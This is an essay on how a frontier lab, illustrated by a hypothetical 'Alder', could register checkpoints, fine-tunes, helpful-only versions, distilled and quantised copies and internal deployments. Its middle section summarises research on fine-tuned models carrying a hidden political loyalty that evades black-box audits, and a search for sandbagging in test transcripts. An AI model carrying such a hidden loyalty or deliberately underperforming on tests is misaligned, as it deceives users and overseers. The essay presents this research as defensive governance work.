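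If Alder made the same promise, it would have to keep the public assistant, Alder Mini and probably the research agent. The promise would not clearly cover the base model, the helpful-only version or the checkpoint at 60%, and it would not cover the abandoned successor, which nobody ever used. Alder could keep or delete these without telling anyone, and it would have good reasons for either. Deleted files cannot be stolen, and the successor would be among the most valuable files a thief could take. But if a finished model turns out to deceive its users, staff can test earlier checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began.

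Alder should keep the registry entry even if it deletes the file. The entry should then give the date of deletion, the person who approved it and the hash of the deleted weights. The hash would identify the deleted file, but it could not show that no other copy survived. To show that, Alder would need a list, made while the file still existed, of everywhere staff had copied it.

### Which rule to adopt

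Recording every saved file is the most complete rule and the easiest to automate. Alder's storage system could create 2,160 entries in 90 days without human help. But each entry is supposed to have an owner, a test status and a list of people with access. Nobody will maintain those for thousands of files that each differ from the next by an hour of training, so staff would soon learn to ignore the registry.

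A registry could give each run one entry with an automatic log of its files, which is close to what EleutherAI did with Pythia. The log would list each checkpoint's step, hash, loss, location and deletion date, and would include the branches abandoned when a run is rewound. The entry would exist from the first day, so an abandoned run would be recorded even if it produced nothing. However, a single entry can hide very different uses. If one team builds a research agent on a checkpoint from day 60, the run's entry might still read "in training, not deployed".

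This rule also needs a minimum size, because labs run many experiments. The Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, 10²³ FLOP, is probably too low. OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other R&D spending in 2024 could have paid for about 8,000 runs of that size, assuming chips that run at 10% of full speed and cost $2 an hour. A minimum of 10²⁴ FLOP would cut that to about 800, and the true number would be much lower because many experiments are far smaller. At Alder, a run of that size would occupy the whole cluster for about 14 hours. Alder would have to lower the minimum as training methods improve, and it should add up the compute along each line of descent so that nobody can avoid an entry by splitting one run into several.

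The remaining option is to record a checkpoint when somebody tests it, copies it, trains it further or keeps it after the run ends. This keeps the list short and focused on weights that people use, but it misses a run until one of those things happens. Taken literally, the rule would also add too many entries, because software measures the loss of every checkpoint, which is a kind of test, and the K2 Team's routine would have kept about 90 milestone copies from one run.

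A registry can avoid most of the difficulty by combining the run entry with narrower versions of these triggers. The table shows how this could work for a run above the minimum size.

| What happens | What the registry records |
|---|---|
| Software saves a checkpoint and measures its loss | A line in the run's log |
| The loss falls below that of the best base model Alder has tested | A flag on the run's entry, and quick safety tests |
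| Staff test a checkpoint for dangerous abilities or deception | A new entry for that checkpoint |
| Staff copy a checkpoint out of the run's storage, or load it to answer requests | A new entry |
| Another job starts training from a checkpoint | A new entry |
| The run finishes | A new entry for the final weights; milestone copies stay in the log |
| Alder pauses the run | A change of status on the run's entry |
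| Alder abandons the run | A new entry for the strongest checkpoint it keeps |
| Alder deletes a file | A deletion date; the line or entry stays |

Finished and abandoned runs are recorded differently because of the testing rule. The base model's test results can usually stand in for those of weaker checkpoints from the same run, so Alder's checkpoint at 60% can stay in the log. The successor's run was abandoned and produced no finished model to test, so its strongest surviving checkpoint needs its own entry.

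Software can detect nearly all of these events. The hardest to detect is a run that somebody starts without an entry. Alder could address this by having its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, reject any training job above the minimum size that lacks a registry identifier. An engineer could still train on rented chips, but would first have to copy the weights out of Alder's storage, and that copy would create an entry.

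## Are fine-tuned and helpful-only versions separate models?

A fine-tuned or helpful-only version has different weights from its parent and may behave very differently, so each needs its own registry entry. It is less clear whether separate entries are needed when an engineer saves a fine-tune as a small add-on file that leaves the parent's weights untouched, or when a lab sells one set of weights as two products with different safeguards.

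### Fine-tunes that fit in a small file

A full fine-tune can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. Alder's main model has 500 billion weights, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, which makes 100 million weights. Its adapter consists of two thin matrices: A has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. To run the fine-tuned model, software replaces W with:

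W + A × B

Multiplying A by B gives a change for each of the 100 million weights, but A and B together hold only 320,000 numbers, 0.32% of the number of weights. If Alder adapted its whole model this way, each adapter would take up about 3.2 gigabytes. Adapters for 300 customers would take up about 960 gigabytes, slightly less than one more copy of the model.

An adapter does nothing without the weights it modifies, so the registry should record the two as a pair. If Alder's security staff hashed only the large weights files, they would find one unchanged public assistant on servers running 300 different models. An engineer can also calculate W + A × B once and save the result as an ordinary weights file. That file has a new hash but gives practically the same answers as the pair, so the registry should link it to the pair.

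An adapter may also fit more than one parent. Alder's base model, public assistant, helpful-only version and research agent all have the same shape, so software could load an adapter made for one onto any of the others. Five adapters would give 20 combinations. Most would be useless, but an adapter made to help the public assistant work with Alder's code might turn the helpful-only version into a coding agent that refuses very little. Alder could log each adapter when someone saves it and create a registry entry for a combination the first time someone loads it. For customers' adapters, the fine-tuning service already records the parent, data and owner, so software could fill in most of the entry.

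### Why labs make a version that does not refuse

Refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose Alder gives its public assistant 100 dangerous tasks, and it refuses 90 and completes 8 of the other 10. It scores 8%, although it might have completed about 80 if it had tried them all. Anyone who stole the weights and trained away the refusals, or tricked the assistant into complying, would have a model that scores closer to 80%.

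Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. It reported that the fully trained model kept refusing, while the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one on its own. The refusals were reassuring about the product, but they didn't show what the weights could do. Only the helpful-only result could show that the risk was low even without refusals.

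Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in its biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5.1. Refusals had lowered scores on tests of whether the model could help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, so several of the published scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic didn't think this changed its conclusions significantly. The label "helpful-only" therefore describes how a model was trained and doesn't guarantee that it will answer everything. A registry entry should give the measured refusal rate as well as the label.

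Anthropic describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1, as tested, as having no safeguards. This can mislead, because Mythos 5.1 has been through safety training and refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was tested without the classifiers that normally surround it. A registry therefore needs one field for refusal training, which changes the weights, and another for the classifiers, which are part of the running system.

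The lineage of a helpful-only version also needs care, because a lab can make one by leaving out the refusal training or by taking a finished model and training the refusals away. The parent is the base model or an early post-training checkpoint in the first case and the finished assistant in the second. Anthropic has described harmlessness training as "removed," which could mean either method. The method could affect the results, since a model that had refusals trained out of it might keep traces of them.

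In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the testing practices of seven companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reported testing a helpful-only model. Neither had reported fine-tuning that model on the dangerous subject being tested, which a well-resourced thief could do. The comparison is more than a year old, and the other labs may have had helpful-only versions without reporting them.

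### Which snapshot earned the score?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots with broad safety training, multiple helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate, according to its system card. Some snapshots did better on tests involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its final assessment, and many of its published scores for dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot did best.

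This can produce a set of results that no single model achieved. Suppose a helpful-only snapshot scores 70 on biology and 50 on hacking, while the release candidate scores 45 and 60. The combined assessment would list 70 and 60. That is a sensible way to decide whether a release is safe, because it reduces the chance of missing an ability that doesn't show up in one snapshot. But if Alder copied 70 and 60 into the release candidate's entry, the model would seem to have become much worse at biology when staff later reran the tests.

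Each score should be recorded in the entry for the snapshot it came from, and the release's entry can link to the combined assessment. This would also help staff check the tests themselves. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two part-trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar signs. If the grader had found sandbagging, staff would have needed to know which snapshot produced each suspicious transcript.

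Even a careful system card can leave it unclear which version was tested. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section on weapons and autonomy used the final snapshot, but a few pages later it explains that several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Printing a registry identifier beside each score would make this clear.

### Who may use a helpful-only version

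The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked labs which safeguards they required for wide internal use of frontier models. One option was to give time-limited access to helpful-only models only to staff who applied with a legitimate research need. Two of the five labs listed in the survey chose it. OpenAI referred instead to its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra controls during development for models that reach, or are likely to reach, its "Critical" level. OpenAI had no such model at the time, and its answer did not mention helpful-only versions. Another lab wrote that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

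These answers are the companies' own accounts, and a ticked box doesn't show how many people have access. Only one lab ticked the option for logging all inputs and outputs of its internal models and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Others may also keep logs, since two gave no direct answer. But a lab that restricts access without keeping logs would struggle to show that the restriction worked.

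People outside a lab also use helpful-only models. When testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave most participants in its human-run biology and chemistry exercises a helpful-only snapshot with web search and research tools. They included outside specialists in biological and chemical defence and five biologists with doctorates, who worked with experts on language models. Alder's entry for its helpful-only version should therefore list everyone with access, inside or outside the company, and give a reason and an end date for each. Otherwise, outside testers could easily keep their access after a test ends.

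### One set of weights, several products

Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). That is correct if a model is a set of weights, but customers may notice a difference even in harmless work.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two configurations of the same weights, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Claude Opus 5, which has entirely different weights, scored 52.3%. The gap between the two configurations (5.1 percentage points) was therefore larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (3.5 points).

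Both gaps are uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the difference between Mythos and Fable has a standard error of about 2.3 to 2.8 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to ten points. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote to its results table, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

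The safeguards can also bring in another model's weights, as when Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests flagged in Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the flagged requests covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to distil the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes another safeguard that made Fable 5 less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, without notifying them or switching to another model.

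An entry for Fable 5 that listed only its own weights would therefore leave out part of the system. If Anthropic changed the fallback model, Fable 5 would answer some requests differently even if its own weights stayed the same. The fallback can also matter for security. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If so, testing only the main weights would have missed all of them.

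Mythos 5.1 also runs as more than one system, so the number of models depends on the counting rule. Anthropic relaxes the model's biology safeguards for customers who pass one vetting programme, and in September it planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through another. Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and is open to all Anthropic's large business customers, also runs on Mythos 5.1.

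| What gets an entry | Entries for the 5.1 release | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Set of final weights | 1 | The weights that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share |
| Product name | 3 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security |
| Running system | At least 5, once the cybersecurity programme opens | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 for life sciences, Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity, Claude Security, and the version without classifiers that Anthropic's testers used |

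The helpful-only snapshot is outside all of these counts because it has different weights and was never a product.

Counting by weights suits the security team, because one stolen file would give a thief the model behind all of these products, while staff who decide what a customer may do are better served by counting running systems. Alder can serve both groups with one entry for the weights shared by the public assistant and Alder 4 Trusted, and a linked record for each configuration that names its classifiers, any fallback model and the customers who have access. If the two had unconnected entries, staff who found a fault in the public assistant's weights might not realise that Alder 4 Trusted had it too.

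### A fine-tune with a hidden loyalty

The training data of a fine-tune can matter more than any test of the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used adapters to fine-tune small public models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) to favour one particular politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally. The hidden behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to trigger it, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without the right circumstances.

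The researchers then audited the models with black-box methods, talking to them without looking at their weights. They tried five ways of drawing out the secret loyalty, such as asking about it directly. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never found the loyalty, even when they knew the circumstances that triggered it. When they knew the politician, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts. An automated auditing tool did no better until it was given both the politician and the trigger. It then detected the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models, but the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal 70% of the time even before it was trained to be loyal.

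An auditor could in principle try every combination of person and circumstance. With 200 people, 50 circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations for a single fine-tune. If Alder hosted 300 customer adapters, auditing them all would take 60 million.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations at three strengths, randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture, and asked another AI model to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

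| Share of harmful examples | Number to expect in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor missed many of the harmful examples at the top rating, and some of its alarms were false, but finding one real example is enough to start an investigation. The numbers are very small, and the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks harmless. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which have exposed simpler hidden behaviours in earlier research. A model with a cruder or broader loyalty might also be easier to catch by talking to it.

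The experiment suggests that comparing a variant with its parent is not enough for Alder to decide whether old test results still apply. On ordinary conversations, the three main models were almost indistinguishable from their parents, with an average difference in next-token probabilities below 0.006, where zero means identical. A quick comparison would probably have passed all three. Alder should therefore also check a fine-tune's training data before letting it inherit its parent's test results.

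The second is that Alder has to keep the data. A hash of the dataset can later prove that a file is the one the engineer used, but nobody can search a hash for harmful examples. The training system should record which files the job read, because an engineer who planted a loyalty would leave the incriminating file off the form. For customers' fine-tunes, keeping the data may conflict with a promise to delete it. Alder could scan the data before training starts and store the result with the adapter's entry, but it could not repeat the search when better methods became available.

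### Make it, use it, delete it?

Some people who worry about misuse by a lab's own staff have proposed that labs stop keeping helpful-only versions. Staff would do their daily work with models that are useful but still refuse seriously harmful requests. When staff needed a model without refusals for a test, the lab would fine-tune one for it and delete the weights afterwards. If Alder ran four two-week tests a year, its helpful-only weights would exist for eight weeks out of 52, which leaves much less time for anyone to steal or misuse them.

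A more ambitious version of the proposal would train good values into a model so early that a version without them never existed. That would protect against both thieves and insiders, but the lab would have no direct way to find out what its model could do if somebody removed the refusals.

The reason to keep the weights is that labs use them after the original tests are over. When Anthropic audited the behaviour of Mythos 5.1, it had the older Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it play difficult users and set up awkward situations. Each worked through about 2,100 scenarios. A version that refuses would presumably have been worse at playing a criminal or a saboteur. If Anthropic had deleted the helpful-only variant after its original tests, it would have had to make it again.

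Labs also revise their tests, and a lab can compare a model's scores on the old and new tests only if it still has the model's weights. When Anthropic updated a virology test for its newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considered the changes too small to matter. If a lab had to remake a helpful-only model, the new one might differ enough from the first that the lab couldn't tell whether the test or the model had caused a shift of a few points.

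Deleting a helpful-only version also gives limited protection. As long as Alder keeps the base model and its post-training data, anyone who can access both and has enough chips can make a new one. The delete-afterwards rule helps most against people who could copy a finished file but not run a training job.

A reasonable compromise for Alder would be to keep one helpful-only version of each major model, the one used to produce its published danger scores, and delete the other helpful-only snapshots once testing ends. Alder should keep that version in storage that no single person can open, and record a name, a purpose and an end date in its registry entry each time someone loads it. The entries for the deleted snapshots should keep their scores and the training recipe.

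## Are distilled and compressed copies separate models?

Distilled copies and merged models each need their own registry entry, because they have new weights and their parents' test results may not apply to them. A quantised copy can usually be listed under its parent's entry, with its own hash. Distilled copies are the hardest to fit into the counting rules. Alder Mini, for example, shares no weights with the public assistant and took far less compute to train, but it may do most of what the assistant can do.

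### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each point in a text, training tries to reduce this number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

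Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The sky turned". The teacher gives "red" 0.7, "dark" 0.2 and "grey" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched.

In the other form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as ordinary text. The loss is then −ln q for the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "red", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the student doesn't learn that "dark" was also a good answer. The student learns less per token this way, but the method needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can use it on another company's model. OpenAI treats distillation of its models by outsiders as a safety problem in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published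 in November 2026.

Some companies have agreements to train their models on a competitor's outputs. Apple trained four of its five 2026 models with its own data and then refined them using outputs from Google's Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple could list Gemini as the teacher in its registry, but only Google's registry would show which weights produced the outputs.

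The teacher need not be larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, a method many frontier developers now use, in which the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token. DeepSeek-V4's developers first trained a specialist for each subject, then used the specialists to teach one general model. Cursor, a coding-tool company, used the same model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt included a hint.

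In a registry, Cursor's model would be listed as both its own parent and its own teacher.

### How much ability the student keeps

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released a large open model called Inkling and then a smaller one, Inkling-Small, which learned partly from it. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights, and Inkling-Small uses 12 billion of its 276 billion. The scores below come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

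| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 29.7% | 31.6% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, as a rating) | 1238 | 1269 |
| τ³-Banking (banking tasks for an agent) | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 41 | 40 |

The student and teacher have almost equal combined scores, but the student scored about a third lower on the banking tasks and higher on the exam. Thinking Machines Lab also found that the larger model knew more facts. So staff at Alder should not assume that a student is weaker than its teacher at everything, or that one average score shows where it is weaker.

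These results show that a model with less than a third of its teacher's weights can match or beat the teacher on some tests. The final training compute is thus a poor guide to what such a model can do. The results don't isolate the effect of distillation, because Thinking Machines Lab had improved its pretraining data and method before starting on the smaller model, and after distillation it ran two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

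### Counting the student's compute

Suppose Alder makes a smaller student than Alder Mini, with 20 billion weights, and trains it on 25 trillion tokens. By the European Commission's shortcut, this takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³), or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The public assistant generated 5 trillion of the training tokens. Alder kept only the best quarter of its answers, so the assistant generated 20 trillion tokens in all.

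Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, the estimate Thinking Machines Lab uses, while training on a token takes six. The assistant has 500 billion weights, so generating the 20 trillion tokens took 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times the compute used to train the student.

| What Alder counts | Running total (FLOP) | Over the EU's 10²⁵? | Over California's 10²⁶? |
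|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the teacher's text that Alder kept | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the text that Alder threw away | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also the training of the teacher | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total would be the third row. The guidelines count all the private synthetic text a lab generates, but their annex excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. The student would therefore exceed the EU threshold even without its parent's training compute. California's definition doesn't mention text generation, so the total there is probably the first row, about 3% of the threshold.

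The annex also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. If Alder published the assistant's 20 trillion tokens, the student's total would fall from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the student would be the same. The Commission's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model, uses a narrower count. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the count includes only compute that directly updates the weights.

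*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) advised that the compute count for a distilled or quantised model includes the original model's compute, but the annex excludes that compute for distillation. The advice may still give the right outcome when a company distils its own model, because under the Commission's one-lifecycle rule the student may be part of a model that is already over the threshold. The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the Commission expects some students to be separate models and others not.

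A company that distills someone else's model needs to know how many weights the teacher used and how many answers it generated to count the teacher's text, but the teacher's owner may keep the number of weights secret. A registry should record the number of tokens the company requested, including those it discarded, so that staff can at least give a range.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed two ways to stop developers from using distillation to evade compute thresholds. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is over the threshold, which resembles the clause that New York appears to have removed from the RAISE Act. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first proposal would cover Alder's small student in both the EU and the US. Under the second, the student's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training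 would exceed the lowered EU threshold of 10²⁴ but not a lowered American threshold of 10²⁵.

The first proposal is better supported. The tenfold figure is an upper estimate, based partly on cases where the student had a tenth of its teacher's weights but may not have kept all of its ability. In another experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distillation saved 60% of the compute at equal performance, a factor of only 2.5. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. But the first proposal works only if the regulator knows about the teacher.

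### Teachers that never go on sale

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never launches it, and sells a student below the threshold. They call the teacher the "Incognito" model. They argue that whether this would work depends on whether regulators look for models used only internally.

Meta came close to this pattern, though it announced the teacher publicly. In April 2025, it released the open models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) calls Behemoth its most powerful model yet and reports that it beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. Behemoth has nearly two trillion weights and uses 288 billion at a time, while Maverick, which learned from it, uses 17 billion.

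Behemoth never became a product. The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but delayed its release because of poor internal results, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. By August 2025, Meta's new AI team had abandoned it and was building another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). In the meantime, a Meta spokesperson had said that "We haven't released everything we've developed historically", according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

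The counting method also makes a large difference for the Llama 4 models. Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth, the teacher, and Maverick, the student, each trained on 30 trillion, and only active weights count, Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Maverick about 3.1 × 10²⁴. Behemoth would be over the EU threshold and Maverick well under it.

But Maverick learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in pretraining, a method called codistillation. For most of Maverick's data, Meta reused the probabilities that Behemoth was already calculating for its own training. Calculating them for 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that compute counts towards Maverick, its total rises to about 2.0 × 10²⁵, and even half of it would put Maverick over the threshold. The Commission's annex doesn't make clear whether it counts, because the compute helped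 to train a parent model, which the annex excludes, but also contributed to the student's abilities, which the annex generally includes.

Codistillation also makes lineage harder to record. Behemoth's weights changed at every step, so Maverick learned from a long series of versions rather than a single checkpoint. Maverick's parent field should therefore name Behemoth's training run and the range of steps.

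The evidence from 2026 is less clear. The nearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Anthropic reported using the model heavily inside the company for coding and "data generation", which may or may not include writing training text for other models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is a clear case of distillation but a weaker case of a hidden teacher. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* reports that Meta trained the 30-billion-weight model mainly on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* identifies the parent as Muse Spark 1.2, which was closed at the time.

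In October, Meta released the weights of a related model, Muse Spark Open. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that the open version had extra safety training, so its weights probably aren't the exact ones Glimmer was distilled from. Testing the teacher model would still require Meta's own copy.

Specialist teachers such as DeepSeek's may now be the more common kind of hidden teacher. Hugging Face reports that NVIDIA used more than ten to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. A lab doesn't need to sell such models, and one of them could be better at hacking or biology than the general model that learned from it. Under the rule for checkpoints, each would get an entry when staff loaded it to answer requests or grade text. Alder should keep that entry after the student is finished, because the teacher may be the lab's strongest model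 in its subject.

### Merging specialists

The simplest way to merge specialist models is to average each weight across them. Suppose a weight starts at 0.10, and training moves it to 0.16 in a coding specialist and 0.06 in a search specialist. The merged model gets 0.11, so most of each specialist's change to that weight is lost. Merging can still work because skills depend on many weights, and the specialists may not all need to change the same ones. The K2 Team still had to fine-tune its merged model afterwards.

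Models must have the same shape to be averaged, and they usually need a common ancestor. Unrelated models have their hidden units in different orders, so averaging them would mix units with different functions.

EU rules treat merging and distillation differently even when a lab uses them for the same purpose. Suppose a lab spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model and 1 × 10²⁴ on each of five specialists. If it merges them, the European Commission counts the training of every specialist, and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If it instead spends another 1 × 10²⁴ using the five specialists to teach a copy of the base model, the total is 7 × 10²⁴, because the annex excludes the teachers' training. A registry that records each specialist's compute separately lets staff calculate both totals.

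### Does a quantised copy need an entry?

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. The software chooses a scale s, stores the whole number nearest to weight ÷ s, and multiplies that number by s when the model runs. Four bits can represent only 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. In practice, the software picks a separate scale for each small group of weights, which reduces the rounding errors.

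Muse Glimmer needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory in its original form and under 20 when compressed to about four bits per weight. Compression would shrink Alder's main model from 1,000 gigabytes to about 250.

The loss of ability is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its techniques made the model practical on home computers without compromising the quality of its outputs. Meta is describing its own product, and Alder would need measurements of its own model at each precision. A short quiz could miss a loss that matters in long tasks. If the original gets 99.9% of steps right and the quantised copy 99.5%, they would look almost identical on single questions. But in a 200-step task where any mistake causes failure, the original would succeed about 82% of the time and the copy about 37%.

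A lab has good reasons to give every quantised copy its own entry. Each copy is a complete working model, a file a quarter of the size is easier to steal, and staff need to know which file produced a given answer. But the K2 Team's six models would then need 29 entries, 23 of which would mostly repeat their parents' entries. With that much repetition, someone is likely to update one entry and forget the others.

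A line under the parent's entry meets the security and tracing needs if it lists the copy's hash, precision, locations and the date it went into service. The line should also link to a comparison with the original that covers long tasks and refusals as well as short questions. Alder should give the copy a full entry if a comparison finds a real difference, since the parent's results then no longer cover the copy. It should also do so if the copy is trained further after the rounding, which some developers do to recover lost accuracy, because this makes the copy a fine-tune.

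## Should the registry list internal deployments as well as models?

Yes, but internal deployments should have their own records, linked to the weights entries that identify the models. Each deployment record covers one use of a model inside the lab, including who runs it, for what work, with which tools and permissions, and under what monitoring. If Alder lets its research agent start training jobs, the weights and their hash stay the same, but a mistake by the agent could now waste time on thousands of chips or damage the next model.

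The hard part is deciding which uses to record, because staff may run the same model in thousands of slightly different ways, most of which matter only to one team.

### What goes in a deployment record

Suppose everyone at Alder can chat with the public assistant, with the same safeguards that customers have. One engineering team has also given it access to the code that trains Alder's models, and it can approve changes to that code. A registry that lists only weights would show one model for both uses, although only the second could affect all the models Alder trains next. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, covers whole systems for a similar reason, including a model's prompts and the databases it can search.

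Two sets of recommendations suggest most of the fields. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) is a guide written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions for labs to answer. Both are meant for reports to regulators and the public, so a lab would have to add identifiers, an owner and dates to use them in its registry. The table shows what Alder might record for its research agent.

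| Field | Alder's record for the research agent |
|---|---|
| Weights | Registry identifier and hash |
| Relation to public models | Same base model as Alder 4, with newer post-training |
| Tasks | Writing experiment code, running experiments, analysing results |
| Tools and permissions | Reads all research code; starts jobs on up to 500 chips; cannot merge code without a person's approval |
| Autonomy | Works for up to 12 hours without human direction |
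| Safeguards | No classifiers; Alder Mini reads each session and can pause it |
| Logging | All inputs and outputs, kept for 90 days |
| Access | 140 people can use it, 9 can fine-tune it, 6 can copy the weights |
| Prohibited uses | Changing evaluation results; reading customers' data |
| Owner | Head of the research tools team |
| Status and dates | In limited use since 3 March |
| Last assessment | Date, and a link to the results |

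Delaney and colleagues recommend counting people separately for each kind of access, because a person who can copy the weights can do more damage than one who can only query the model. They would also count people with access to helpful-only versions, and include retired models that are still highly capable. They want labs to disclose whether a model can raise its own permissions and how much of its code goes live without human review.

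Alder Mini would look unimportant in a list ranked by size, but it needs a record too because the research agent's safety depends on it. If a lab relies partly on AI models to control other models, the guide recommends assessing how capable and trustworthy the controlling models are.

### Weeks or months before release

Labs usually run their newest models internally before anyone outside can use them. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. The interval may have shrunk since. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, the only outside users were a small group of cybersecurity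 partners.

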